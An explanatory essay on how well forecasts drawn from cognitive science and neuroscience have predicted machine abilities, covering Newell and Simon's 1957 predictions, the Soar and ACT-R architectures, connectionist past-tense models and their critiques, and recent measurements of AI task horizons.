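# Do cognitive science and neuroscience help forecast general AI capability?

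## What forecasts from the study of minds and brains claim, and how to score them

Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, philosophers and computer scientists, and neuroscience is the study of the brain and nerves. Since the 1950s, people in both fields have forecast what machines would be able to do, what they would never do by a given method, and how much computing power intelligence would take. Many of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most intellectual tasks as well as people. Definitions of AGI vary, and a forecast means little without its author's definition.

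The human brain is the only undisputed case of general intelligence, so anyone who knows how it works ought to know something about what a machine would need. It also shows that general intelligence is physically possible and can run on little energy. The brain uses less than one kilowatt-hour a day, while training a large chatbot takes gigawatt-hours (Andrei Popescu-Belis, *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, 2026).

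One case is a poor basis for generalising, however. The brain has neurons, a long childhood, a body and a need for sleep, and nobody can tell from the brain alone which of these intelligence depends on and which are accidents of evolution. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) recount a further reason for doubt, from engineering, which the AI researcher Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, programs with human knowledge built into them did well for a while and then lost to general methods of learning and search that used more computation. Sutton's lesson is about how to build systems, so it doesn't show that knowledge of minds is useless for predicting them, but it does put the burden of proof on whoever thinks it useful.

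### Symbolic systems, neural networks and scaling

Most of the disputes are about the difference between two ways of building a machine that thinks. A symbolic system stores explicit symbols and transforms them by rules that depend on their form. Early designs for machine translation worked this way. The program would analyse the forms of the words, then the grammar of the sentence, then its meaning, and would build a sentence in the other language from a logical formula for that meaning. People had to supply all the knowledge by hand, which was very expensive.

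A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, giving some connections more weight than others, and passes on a result. Training adjusts the connection strengths, which start out random, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. In each round, the network makes a guess about an example, a formula measures how wrong the guess was (the "loss"), and an algorithm shifts every connection strength slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. After many rounds, engineers test the network on examples they held back, to check that it has not simply memorised the others.

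A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Each prediction can be checked because the text already contains the correct next word. Older statistical models made these predictions by counting how often sequences of up to about five words occurred. Neural networks do better partly because they have to group similar words together to predict well. In 2017 a team at Google published the Transformer, a design that adjusts the network's representation of each word based on the words around it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, then built larger and larger Transformers, and around 2022 trained them further on human ratings of their answers. More recently, companies have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, to improve coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Current chatbots have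 therefore learned from more than text prediction, which makes it harder to score forecasts about what text prediction alone can achieve.

Scaling means improving a network by enlarging it and giving it more training data and computation. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis behind it. According to the weak version, loss on held-back examples falls as a power law of the computation spent in training:

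loss ≈ a × C^k

Here C is the computation, a is a constant and k is a negative number, which early work put between −0.07 and −0.35 depending on the task. Halving the loss takes about seven times the computation when k is −0.35 and about 20,000 times when k is −0.07. The weak version has held up across many kinds of network. The strong version adds that new abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss goes down. People care about the strong version when they forecast AGI, but it is much harder to test.

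### Requirement, sufficiency and quantity claims

A requirement claim has the form "no system without X will be able to do Y", where X is something human minds are thought to have. An example is the claim that no machine without explicit symbols will master grammar. One working system that does Y without X refutes the claim, even if many others have failed. For example, birds have no neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, but crows solve problems with tools, which surprised ornithologists. Other regions of the bird's brain do the same work, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk.

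A machine refutes the claim that ability Y requires X only if it really does Y and really lacks X. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to add and subtract by tapping his hoof, was reading the faces and posture of his questioners. Showing that a system lacks X is often harder, because a network may acquire X in training. Researchers trained a language model only on transcripts of a simple board game and found that the activity of its units represented the state of the board. This result can be taken to support the claim that a machine needs a model of the board to play, but not the claim that a programmer must build that model in. Anyone who claims that Y requires X therefore has to specify whether X must be built in or can be learned, and the claim cannot be refuted if its defenders treat every success as proof that the system had X.

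Failing a test is weaker evidence that an animal or AI system lacks an ability than it seems. Zoologists concluded that gibbons did not use tools because gibbons ignored tools laid on the ground. But gibbons live in trees, and their hands are bad at picking things up from a flat surface. When the tools hung from a branch, the gibbons used them readily. Similarly, the language model GPT-3 often failed at math word problems until users added "Let's think step by step" to the question.

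A sufficiency claim has the form "X is enough for Y", usually because the brain does Y with X. One example is the claim that a large enough neural network with enough data will reach general intelligence. In the 1970s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, made both a sufficiency claim and a requirement claim when they held that symbol systems have the necessary and sufficient means for intelligent action. Sufficiency claims take a long time to refute. If a machine has X and cannot do Y, its builders can reply that they put X together badly or need more of it. They may be right, since neural networks disappointed people for decades before large datasets and faster chips made the same basic methods work.

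Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that advocates of the strong scaling hypothesis do not name the abilities that will appear or the scale at which they will appear, so no result could count against them. Researchers also dispute whether the sudden jumps are real. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2023 that arithmetic ability in OpenAI's models no longer appeared abruptly when they replaced an all-or-nothing score with one that gave partial credit. A sufficiency claim becomes testable once its author states an ability, an amount of X and a date, and few authors have done so.

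A quantity claim is a forecast that intelligence needs a certain amount of computation, memory or data, such as that a machine will match a person when it performs as many operations per second as the brain. If the number is meant as a minimum, a machine that manages with far less refutes the claim. If it is meant to be enough, a machine that has that amount and still fails is evidence against the claim, though defenders can reply that the machine used the wrong method. The choice of unit can also mislead, in estimates for machines as well as for animals. Bees have learned abstract rules about sameness and difference, although Karl von Frisch, who decoded the honeybee dance, thought that a bee's brain, the size of a grass seed, was "not made for thinking". Bees' neurons are very densely packed, so the size of the brain was a bad measure of what it could do.

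### Theories of people and forecasts about machines

Psychologists test theories of how humans think against people's errors, their reaction times, and the order in which children learn things, but only the behavior of machines can test a forecast of what machines will do. Deriving such a forecast from a theory of human thinking requires an extra premise, that a machine must do the task the way people do it, or at least under the same constraints. Writers often leave that premise unstated.

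One argument holds that children hear too little speech to learn grammar without innate help. By Popescu-Belis's account, children hear at most a few thousand words a day, while the training text of the largest language models would fill a large public library. A model that learns grammar from that much text does little to weaken the argument about children, but it does refute the stronger claim that no general learner could learn grammar from any amount of text. Many famous arguments in this field were theories about people that readers took for forecasts about machines, though some authors encouraged that reading and a few made the forecast themselves.

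Language technology can also advance without explaining much about the human mind. Popescu-Belis concludes that seventy years of it have not substantially deepened our understanding of how people process language, and he finds almost nothing in a Transformer that resembles a brain beyond units passing signals along connections. A team leader in the field reportedly said in the 1980s, "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves." He was talking about engineering, and the linguists he fired may still have been right about language.

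### A rule for scoring

Scoring a forecast of this sort takes five entries:

1. The exact wording, hedges included. "Cannot", "will not soon" and "does not yet" are different forecasts.
2. The date, which fixes what the forecaster could have known and what kind of machine he or she had in view.
3. The test implied: what a machine would have to do for the forecast to be wrong, in terms that the forecaster would have accepted at the time.
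4. The outcome, along with any reply from the forecaster.
5. If the forecast failed, whether the fault lay in the science or in the step from the science to the forecast.

For example, in 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT "may well predict, incorrectly" that "John is too stubborn to talk to" means that John will not talk to anyone. Asterisk reports that readers immediately tested this by asking ChatGPT, which gave the right interpretation. Chomsky was right about how English speakers understand the sentence, but the article drew the wrong inference about what a network could learn. The forecast's score still needs a qualification, because the article said "may well" rather than "will", and one correct answer does not prove that ChatGPT grasped the rule.

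No scoring rule can correct for a biased choice of cases. People remember conspicuous failures, while forecasts that came true soon sound like common sense. Whoever compiles the list also knows the outcomes, and can find somebody who predicted almost any of them. Asterisk points out a similar bias in animal research, where publishers want surprising abilities and few people care about a salmon that fails a mirror test. Well-known cases can therefore show how forecasts go wrong, but not how often. Measuring the failure rate requires collecting predictions before the outcomes are known, and comparing them with those of forecasters who know nothing about minds and simply extend a trend.

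### What AI systems could do in late 2026

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates tasks, mostly in software and research, by how long they take a skilled person, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated this "time horizon" at 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, from March 2023, and at 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with an uncertainty range of 170 to 729 minutes. Since 2024 the horizon had doubled every 89 days. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

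In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from the news site The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Models do less well on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them good enough to use. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) adds that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

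AI models score lower on everyday work inside the AI companies than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeed on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam used company data to estimate how long a task can be for a model to succeed 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for badly posed tasks. In early 2026, METR's chart had already reached four hours at the same success rate.

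AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. Five years ago, OpenAI's researchers celebrated a model that scored 55% on a test of grade-school problems on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI, which then declared the set saturated, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch's new test, which Burnham describes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August 2026.

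## Newell, Simon and the unified cognitive architectures

The first well-known dated forecasts of this kind came from two men who treated writing programs and studying human thought as one project. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, and Allen Newell worked together at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh and at the RAND Corporation. In November 1957, Simon gave a banquet address to a society of operations researchers, who use mathematics to improve business and military decisions. The text was joint work. In its printed form, Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, predicted that within ten years:

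1. a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out;
2. a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a computer would write music that critics credited with considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

### What the forecasts rested on

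Their main evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program that Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had written to find proofs in symbolic logic. It worked backwards from a theorem, looking for an axiom or earlier theorem that would yield it, and used rules of thumb ("heuristics") to skip unpromising branches, because trying every possible sequence of steps would have taken far too long. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) also offered the program as a theory of human problem solving, since it predicted which problems a person using the same methods would solve and roughly how long each would take.

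The rest of the evidence was thinner. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a blog post with long extracts from the address, reproduces the list: a program that learned to tell the letters O and A apart, one that designed small electric motors, one that played checkers fairly well, several that could play rudimentary chess, and a computer in Illinois that composed counterpoint in the style of Palestrina. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful examples.

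He also said that problems can be "ill-structured" because their variables are words rather than numbers, because their goal is vague, or because nobody has a workable procedure for solving them. His examples included an executive drafting a sick-leave policy. Chess and theorem proving are ill-structured only in the last of these ways, since their rules and goals are definite. Simon and Newell went wrong by using evidence of progress on that kind of problem to forecast progress on all ill-structured problems.

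### How the forecasts turned out

A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, forty years after the address, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov over six games. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, observed that no major chess federation had put its title at stake, though few people doubted that Kasparov was the best player alive.

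Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program considered only a few moves in each position, chosen to serve goals such as keeping the king safe, because they thought people played that way. Deep Blue instead examined some 200 million positions a second. Knowing how people play chess did not help to forecast when a machine would win, though knowing the game itself may have been more useful. On the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, a man who had read about the RAND program recalls that he laughed at the forecast because he knew too much about chess.

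Sullivan's best candidate for the theorem was a 1996 proof, in which software at Argonne National Laboratory settled an algebra question that Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s. The computer proved the theorem, but a person had thought of it, so only half of the forecast came true. The systems that now solve research-level problems are language models, which do not descend from the Logic Theorist.

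Sullivan could not think of anything that matched the music forecast. David Cope's program, which composed in the style of Bach from the 1980s on, is a reasonable candidate, although critics disagreed about the results.

The forecast about psychology, the one closest to Newell and Simon's own research, failed most plainly. Computer models remain influential in psychology, but most of its theories have never taken that form. Simon never gave up the idea behind the forecast. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him as holding that programs have the same claim to be theories as the differential equations of physics. According to Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, Newell and Simon's approach dominated the study of problem solving for more than three decades, but by the early 1990s it had stopped driving research, and psychologists had abandoned their method of inferring people's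 strategies from what they said while thinking aloud.

In an exchange of emails, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. But the forecasts gave a period of ten years, and nothing on the list had happened by 1967. His view is more defensible if the question is whether computers could ever do such things.

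### "Any work that a man can do"

In the 1957 address Simon also said that the range of problems machines could handle would come to equal that of the human mind "in a visible future", but he gave no date. Soon afterwards he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite this from his 1965 book, but Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, traced it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon distinguished what machines would be able to do from what it would be economical to have them do. He expected people to keep their advantage in work on rough ground, some loosely defined problem solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had a machine of general human-level intelligence in mind. Still, the claim about capability covers "any work", and it was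 false twenty years after either date, though Simon's guess about which jobs would be hardest to automate has held up better.

Much of this optimism rested on the premise that chess and logic contain the essence of intelligence, so a program good at them would only need to be extended to reach general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a similar assumption in the 1970s when he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence.

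Not everyone agreed at the time. Muehlhauser quotes Claude Shannon, who in 1961 compared the brain with the computers of the day. Shannon noted that the brain works in parallel, that its local wiring looks rather random, and that it survives the loss of many parts. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation would need a different sort of computer, in which groups of components perform functions together and no single component has a simple job. This is a fair description of the neural networks that later did both tasks. It was a good forecast based on the study of the brain, although Shannon gave no date and in 1963 expected little that was spectacular from simulated nerve nets in the next decade or two. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level machines within twenty years and 42% thought they would take more than fifty.

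### Newell's case for one theory of cognition

Newell and Simon continued to record people thinking aloud as they solved puzzles, and published the results in *Human Problem Solving* (1972). By then Newell was growing frustrated with psychology. Psychologists had separate theories for short-term memory, reading and choosing between two buttons, and they could choose whatever assumptions suited each experiment. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), he argued that the same mind does all of these things with the same memories and the same way of learning, so a theory of it should be a single program. Each new experiment would then constrain the whole theory. Such a program, with a fixed set of memories and processes meant to account for all human cognition, is called a cognitive architecture.

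He added an argument from the nervous system. A small circuit of neurons takes about a hundredth of a second to do anything, and people make simple decisions in about a second. That leaves time for only about a hundred steps in sequence, so the mind cannot be doing a long serial calculation.

### One decision in Soar

Newell's own candidate was Soar, which he developed in the early 1980s with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes the current version. Its basic unit of thought is a decision about what to do next. For example, Soar might be given an empty five-gallon jug, an empty three-gallon jug and a well, with the goal of getting exactly one gallon into the smaller jug.

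1. **Problem space.** Soar represents the puzzle as a set of states (how much water each jug holds) and operators that lead from one state to another: filling a jug, emptying it, or pouring one into the other. Working memory holds the current state, in which both jugs are empty.
2. **Production rules.** These are if-then rules, and all those whose conditions match working memory fire at once. One rule proposes filling any jug that is not full, so it fires twice and puts forward two operators: fill the large jug and fill the small one. The rules for emptying and pouring do not match, because there is no water yet.
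3. **Impasse.** Other rules may express preferences between the proposed operators. If this agent has none that apply, a fixed procedure looks for a winner, finds a tie and makes no choice.
4. **Subgoal.** Soar automatically creates a second state inside working memory, which records the reason for the impasse. The new goal is to break the tie. One way is to try out each operator on an imaginary copy of the jugs. Filling the small jug first leads to the goal in four moves: fill it, pour it into the large jug, fill it again, and pour until the large jug is full, which leaves one gallon. Every route that begins with the large jug takes at least six. Soar records a preference for the small jug, the tie disappears and so does the subgoal. A last rule then carries out the filling.
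5. **Chunking.** Soar traces which facts in the original state led to the result and stores them as a new production rule: with this goal and both jugs empty, prefer to fill the small one. The next time, the rule fires at once and no impasse occurs.

Soar also reaches an impasse when no rule proposes an operator, or when it lacks the knowledge to apply the operator it has selected. It always responds by creating a subgoal and running the same cycle within it, so planning and reflection need no separate mechanisms. Chunking also accounts for the way people speed up with practice, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Newell and Rosenbloom showed that a learner who stores ever larger chunks would improve in the same way.

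Soar was once a simpler theory than it is now. *Memory As A Monadic Control Construct In Problem-Solving* records the original assumption that all long-term learning occurs by chunking. The version Laird describes has separate memories for facts and for past episodes, learning from reward, and a spatial system for mental images. He illustrates the two memories and the spatial system with an exercise in which you imagine the word WOW, turn it upside down to get MOM, and say when you last saw that person's sister. The spatial system produces the image, the memory for facts supplies the meaning of MOM and the identity of your aunt, and the memory for episodes supplies the last meeting. These additions make Soar more plausible as a model of the mind, but each also implies that the earlier, smaller set of parts was not enough.

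### Memory in ACT-R

The other long-lived architecture is ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed from work he began in the 1970s. It also has production rules and a memory for facts, but beneath these symbols lies a layer of numbers that determines how fast and how reliably a person retrieves each fact. The most important number is the fact's base-level activation:

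B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d)

Here n is the number of times the person has used the fact, each t is the time in seconds since one of those uses, and d is a decay rate that modellers nearly always set to 0.5. With that value, each use contributes one divided by the square root of its age.

Suppose a child has practised 7 × 8 = 56 three times, 100, 400 and 2,500 seconds ago. The contributions are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, which add up to 0.17, so B is ln(0.17), about −1.77. After an hour without practice, the ages are 3,700, 4,000 and 6,100 seconds, the sum is 0.045 and B is −3.10. Retrieval time in ACT-R is proportional to e^−B, so other things being equal the child takes nearly four times as long to retrieve the answer. If activation falls below a threshold, retrieval usually fails. If the child had also practised four seconds ago, the original sum would be 0.5 higher and B would be −0.40.

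In the full model, the current context and some random noise raise or lower this value. Anderson justifies the formula by arguing that it estimates how likely a memory is to be useful now. He and Lael Schooler found that words in newspaper headlines and in speech to children recur in much the same pattern, with recent and frequent words the most likely to appear again.

The equation has fitted human response times and errors in many experiments. *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025) counts more than 700 articles related to ACT-R. But a formula for how quickly a person forgets does not help predict what a machine will be able to do, and a machine need not forget at that rate.

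### Architectures as a route to general intelligence

Soar's creators did intend it to apply to machines. In their main paper, published in 1987, they called it an architecture for general intelligence, and Laird still describes it as a way of building agents whose abilities approach those of people. In 2010 Laird and Robert Wray listed twelve requirements for an architecture to reach human-level intelligence, including a symbol system, large and varied stores of knowledge, knowledge about the agent's own thinking, and learning while the agent acts. They thought these requirements were necessary but probably not sufficient. Their list is an unusually explicit set of claims about what human-level intelligence requires.

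They did not give a date, but Ben Goertzel did. He has led a series of projects to build general intelligence from interacting memory and reasoning components. In the title of a 2006 talk, he forecast a positive singularity in ten years "if we really, really try". It did not arrive, but the forecast is nearly impossible to score because it depended on how hard people tried. In 2024 he thought human-level AGI was plausible within three to eight years, partly because of language models.

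Meanwhile, the designers of cognitive architectures had begun to agree. In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, an ACT-R researcher, published a "standard model of the mind", later renamed the Common Model of Cognition. It has perception, action, a working memory, separate long-term memories for facts and skills, and a cycle of about a twentieth of a second in which the mind selects a single action. *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (Rosenbloom, 2025) reports a test by Andrea Stocco and colleagues in which the model predicted how functional circuits in the human brain connect more accurately than standard neuroscience models did.

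The programs also did useful work. TacAir-Soar, a Soar system with more than 5,000 rules, flew some 700 missions as simulated US military pilots during a 48-hour exercise in 1997. Anderson's group built tutoring programs that compare each step a pupil takes with a model of how pupils solve such problems. A randomised trial by RAND in seven US states found that the group's algebra tutor had no effect in the first year but raised high-school pupils' scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the second. In 2020 Iuliia Kotseruba and John Tsotsos surveyed 84 architectures and more than 900 practical projects using them, from psychological experiments to robots and games.

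No general agent emerged. Each system did the job its programmers had given it rules for. *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018) points out that Soar agents have no general knowledge, that Laird had acknowledged the problem in 2012, and that nobody had published any progress on it since. Rosenbloom adds that the field has had essentially no success in devising benchmarks for its progress, because each architecture is incomplete in a different way.

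Even if Soar or the Common Model correctly describes how the human mind is organised, a machine built that way would not necessarily be generally intelligent, because it would also need knowledge and skills. Rosenbloom divides a theory of the whole mind into architecture, the fixed structures, and variable content, the knowledge and skills that run on them. Psychologists can study the architecture because their subjects already have the content. A student given a logic puzzle can already speak English, read the instructions and guess what the experimenter wants. The builder of a machine has to write all of this by hand or find a way for the machine to learn it.

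Content turned out to be much scarcer than architecture, contrary to what researchers assumed when they forecast general intelligence from architectures. Language models have a simple architecture, which Rosenbloom says amounts to a small number of equations, and an enormous amount of learned content. He concludes that any one of them covers a far broader range of problems than any individual cognitive system, even though cognitive architectures have more kinds of memory, learning and reasoning. A defender could object that children acquire their content from much less data than language models do, so the human architecture must contain a powerful way of learning that Soar and ACT-R lack. That is probably true, but it means that these programs were not correct accounts of the mind, as the forecast's first premise requires.

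### The reply from inside the field

Architecture researchers can fairly answer critics who call their work a dead end by pointing to its use in describing language agents. A language model on its own produces text and then stops, and it remembers nothing between sessions unless someone puts the record back into its input. People who want a model to carry out long tasks therefore have to add memory and a procedure for choosing actions. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA), by Sumers et al., uses the older research to describe these additions. The model's input serves as working memory, records of past sessions as memory for episodes, a searchable store of documents as memory for facts, and the model's trained weights and the surrounding code as memory for skills. In each cycle the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out, much as Soar does with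 operators. The paper also likens a production rule, which specifies one possible change to a string of symbols, to a language model, which assigns probabilities to many possible changes to a text.

If this is right, the designers of cognitive architectures correctly identified parts that a next-word predictor lacks. Some Soar researchers go further and use recurring patterns from older architectures to predict which gaps in today's agents engineers will try to fill next. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because CoALA largely describes agents that other people had already built, and any program that works for days needs some memory and some way of choosing what to do.

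The claims about which features are required have held up only in part. Rosenbloom still says generative architectures lack learning during use and deliberate, self-monitoring thought, though he counts step-by-step reasoning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as limited forms of such thought. Models now finish tasks that take a person a working week, so these features are not required for a wide range of skilled work, but they may still be required for the full range of what people can do.

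Soar's developers have started to use language models for knowledge they could never supply themselves. *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration*, by Laird and his colleagues, suggests training a Transformer on an agent's experiences as they happen and using it as one of Soar's memories. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a Soar agent that relies on a language model for common-sense knowledge and for translating between English and its own symbols. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses a language model to write the production rules.

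ACT-R now has a competitor even in fitting human data, where it is strongest. Marcel Binz and colleagues made Centaur, a model of human behavior, by further training Meta's language model Llama 3 on the results of 160 psychological experiments. Rosenbloom objects that Centaur's knowledge consists of masses of numbers that nobody can read as principles, whereas a psychologist can see from an ACT-R model why it predicts a slow answer. This is a serious objection to Centaur as an explanation of people, but it matters much less for forecasting what machines will do. Rosenbloom sees combining the two approaches as one possible way forward, and he does not say when that might produce general intelligence.

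## The connectionists: Rumelhart, McClelland, Elman and Hinton

People had to write down most of the knowledge that Soar and ACT-R used. In the early 1980s a group of researchers, many of them at the University of California, San Diego, worked on machines that would learn their knowledge instead. They held that thought arises from networks of simple units that learn from examples, without explicit rules, a view known as connectionism. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland led the group. Geoffrey Hinton, who had studied experimental psychology before taking a doctorate in AI, worked with them, and the psycholinguist Jeffrey Elman was a colleague at San Diego.

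In 1986 the group published a two-volume book, *Parallel Distributed Processing*. In its opening chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton asked why people are smarter than machines that are quicker and more precise. The classic answer in AI was that the machines lacked the right software. The three argued instead that the brain is a different kind of computer, in which a great many slow units work on a problem together, and that this suits it to seeing, remembering and understanding language.

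Several of the connectionists' expectations have held up better than anything their rivals forecast at the time. They expected that networks would behave as if they followed rules nobody had written into them, that learning to predict the next word would teach a network the categories of grammar, and that a fairly shallow network could match what people do in an instant. These expectations have proved largely right about machines, though nobody said when they would come true. Researchers still dispute whether people learn the same way.

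### A network that learned the past tense

The English past tense was a standard example of a mental rule. Small children often say "went" and "came" at first, then start to say "goed" and "comed", and later return to the correct forms. They also put the regular ending on verbs that an experimenter has invented. Since no adult says "goed", psychologists concluded that the child must have discovered a rule.

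Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, proposed another explanation. A honeycomb has a regular structure because of the forces that balls of wax exert on each other, and it contains no statement of the rule that describes it. They thought the past tense might work the same way, and built a network that turned the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense:

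1. **Encoding.** A program splits the verb into overlapping triples of sounds. "Cat", for example, becomes start-k-a, k-a-t and a-t-end. With 35 sounds there are 42,875 possible triples, too many for the computers of the day, so the program describes each triple by broader features, such as a vowel between two consonants that stop the breath. There are 460 input units, one for each feature.
2. **Passing signals on.** Every input unit connects to each of 460 output units, which makes 211,600 connections, all starting at zero. Each output unit adds up the signals it receives, and the further the total exceeds its threshold, the likelier it is to switch on.
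3. **Learning.** The program compares the output with the correct past tense, unit by unit. If a unit stayed off when it should have been on, every connection to it from an active input unit goes up by one. If it was wrongly on, they go down by one.
4. **Decoding.** A separate procedure finds the string of sounds that best accounts for the active output units.

A toy version with eight inputs and eight outputs shows how this can produce children's errors. In 17 of its 18 patterns the network had to replace unit 7 with unit 8 or the reverse, and in the one exception it had to leave them unchanged. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained it on the exception and one regular pattern, 20 times each, and it got about 90% of the output units right. Then they introduced all 18 patterns. The regular patterns all pushed the connections towards swapping, so the network began to swap in the exceptional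 case too. After 40 rounds it still got the exception wrong more than half the time, but by 500 it was almost always right, using the same connections for both the rule and the exception.

They trained the full network for ten rounds on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. Then they added 410 less common verbs, most of them regular, and trained it for another 190 rounds. The training took 260 hours of computer time. For about 20 rounds after the new verbs were added, the network favored forms like "gived" over irregular forms it had already learned. It then slowly recovered and ended with almost no errors on all 420 verbs. Given 86 verbs it had never seen, it produced over 90% of the sound features correctly. Its answers included "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", but also "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour".

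Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a rule need not be "anything more than a description of the language". They also made two claims that have held up for machines. They suspected that similar ideas would help to explain other aspects of language learning, and they said it was simply mistaken to argue that networks lacked the computing power for operations that rule systems handle easily.

### Pinker and Prince's reply

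The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied two years later in *On Language and Connectionism*. They called the network a tour de force but denied that it was a correct theory of how children learn the past tense. One of their criticisms was about its results on the 72 unseen regular verbs. For 48 of them, the correct form was the only strong response. For 12, the correct form competed with a wrong one, for six only wrong forms were strong, and for six there was no strong response at all. Rumelhart and McClelland had counted 60 successes out of the 66 verbs that drew a strong response. Pinker and Prince counted 24 failures out of 72, or 33%, and pointed out that no adult is at a loss for the past tense of "soak", one of the six verbs that drew no strong response.

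Their other objections concerned the design:

- Triples of sounds cannot represent every word. The Australian language Oykangand has the words *algal* (straight) and *algalgal* (ramrod straight), which contain exactly the same triples. "Slit" and "silt", which people hear as similar, have none in common.
- The network received only sounds, so it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses.
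- Nothing in it stood for "any verb". It could not learn to add the ending whatever the verb sounds like, and it failed on verbs that shared too few features with those in training.
- The childlike dip in performance came from the training schedule, in which the share of regular verbs jumped from 20% to 80%. In the children's speech that Pinker and Prince examined, the share stayed close to 50% before and during the period of errors.

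They also sketched a program that forms rules, strengthens each rule with every example, and lets the rules compete. The program would show some of the same childlike effects, so those effects were not evidence for networks in particular.

Beyond these points about one network and about children, Pinker and Prince argued that many of the network's faults could not be fixed, or could be fixed only by copying the symbolic theory. This was a claim about what machines require, and Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a broader one in the same year.

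### The retests

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, tested the claim with a network of a kind that engineers had developed for machine translation. It reads a verb one sound at a time, in order, so "slit" and "silt" are different inputs made of the same parts. It then produces the past tense one sound at a time. Nobody told it anything about how English sounds work. They trained it on about 80% of a set of 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and compared it with a program that learns explicit rules. The table gives the percentage of verbs each got right:

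| Verbs | Network | Rule learner |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, seen in training | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Regular, new | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Irregular, seen in training | 97.6 | 0.0 |
| Irregular, new | 28.6 | 0.0 |

The network's only errors on new irregular verbs were forms such as "throwed", which people tend to say when they don't know that a verb is irregular. It also got a few right, including "slung" and "withdrew". So a network can master the task without built-in rules or a built-in symbol for "any verb". Kirov and Cotterell left open whether the network had learned something equivalent in training. They wrongly said that the 1986 network was never tested on verbs held back from training.

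Kirov and Cotterell also claimed that their network resembled people in how it handled invented verbs. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, confirmed that the network was accurate but not that it resembled people. They trained 20 copies of it from different random starting connections, ten on each of two largely overlapping lists of verbs, and compared each copy with the past tenses that volunteers had given to verbs like "scride". All the copies were nearly perfect on real verbs, but their correlation with the volunteers' answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell's figures were at the high end. When Corkery and colleagues treated 50 copies as 50 volunteers and pooled their answers, the fit was still worse than that of an older rule-based model. *Inflecting when there's no majority* (2020)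 also reports limitations with German plurals, which have no predominant ending.

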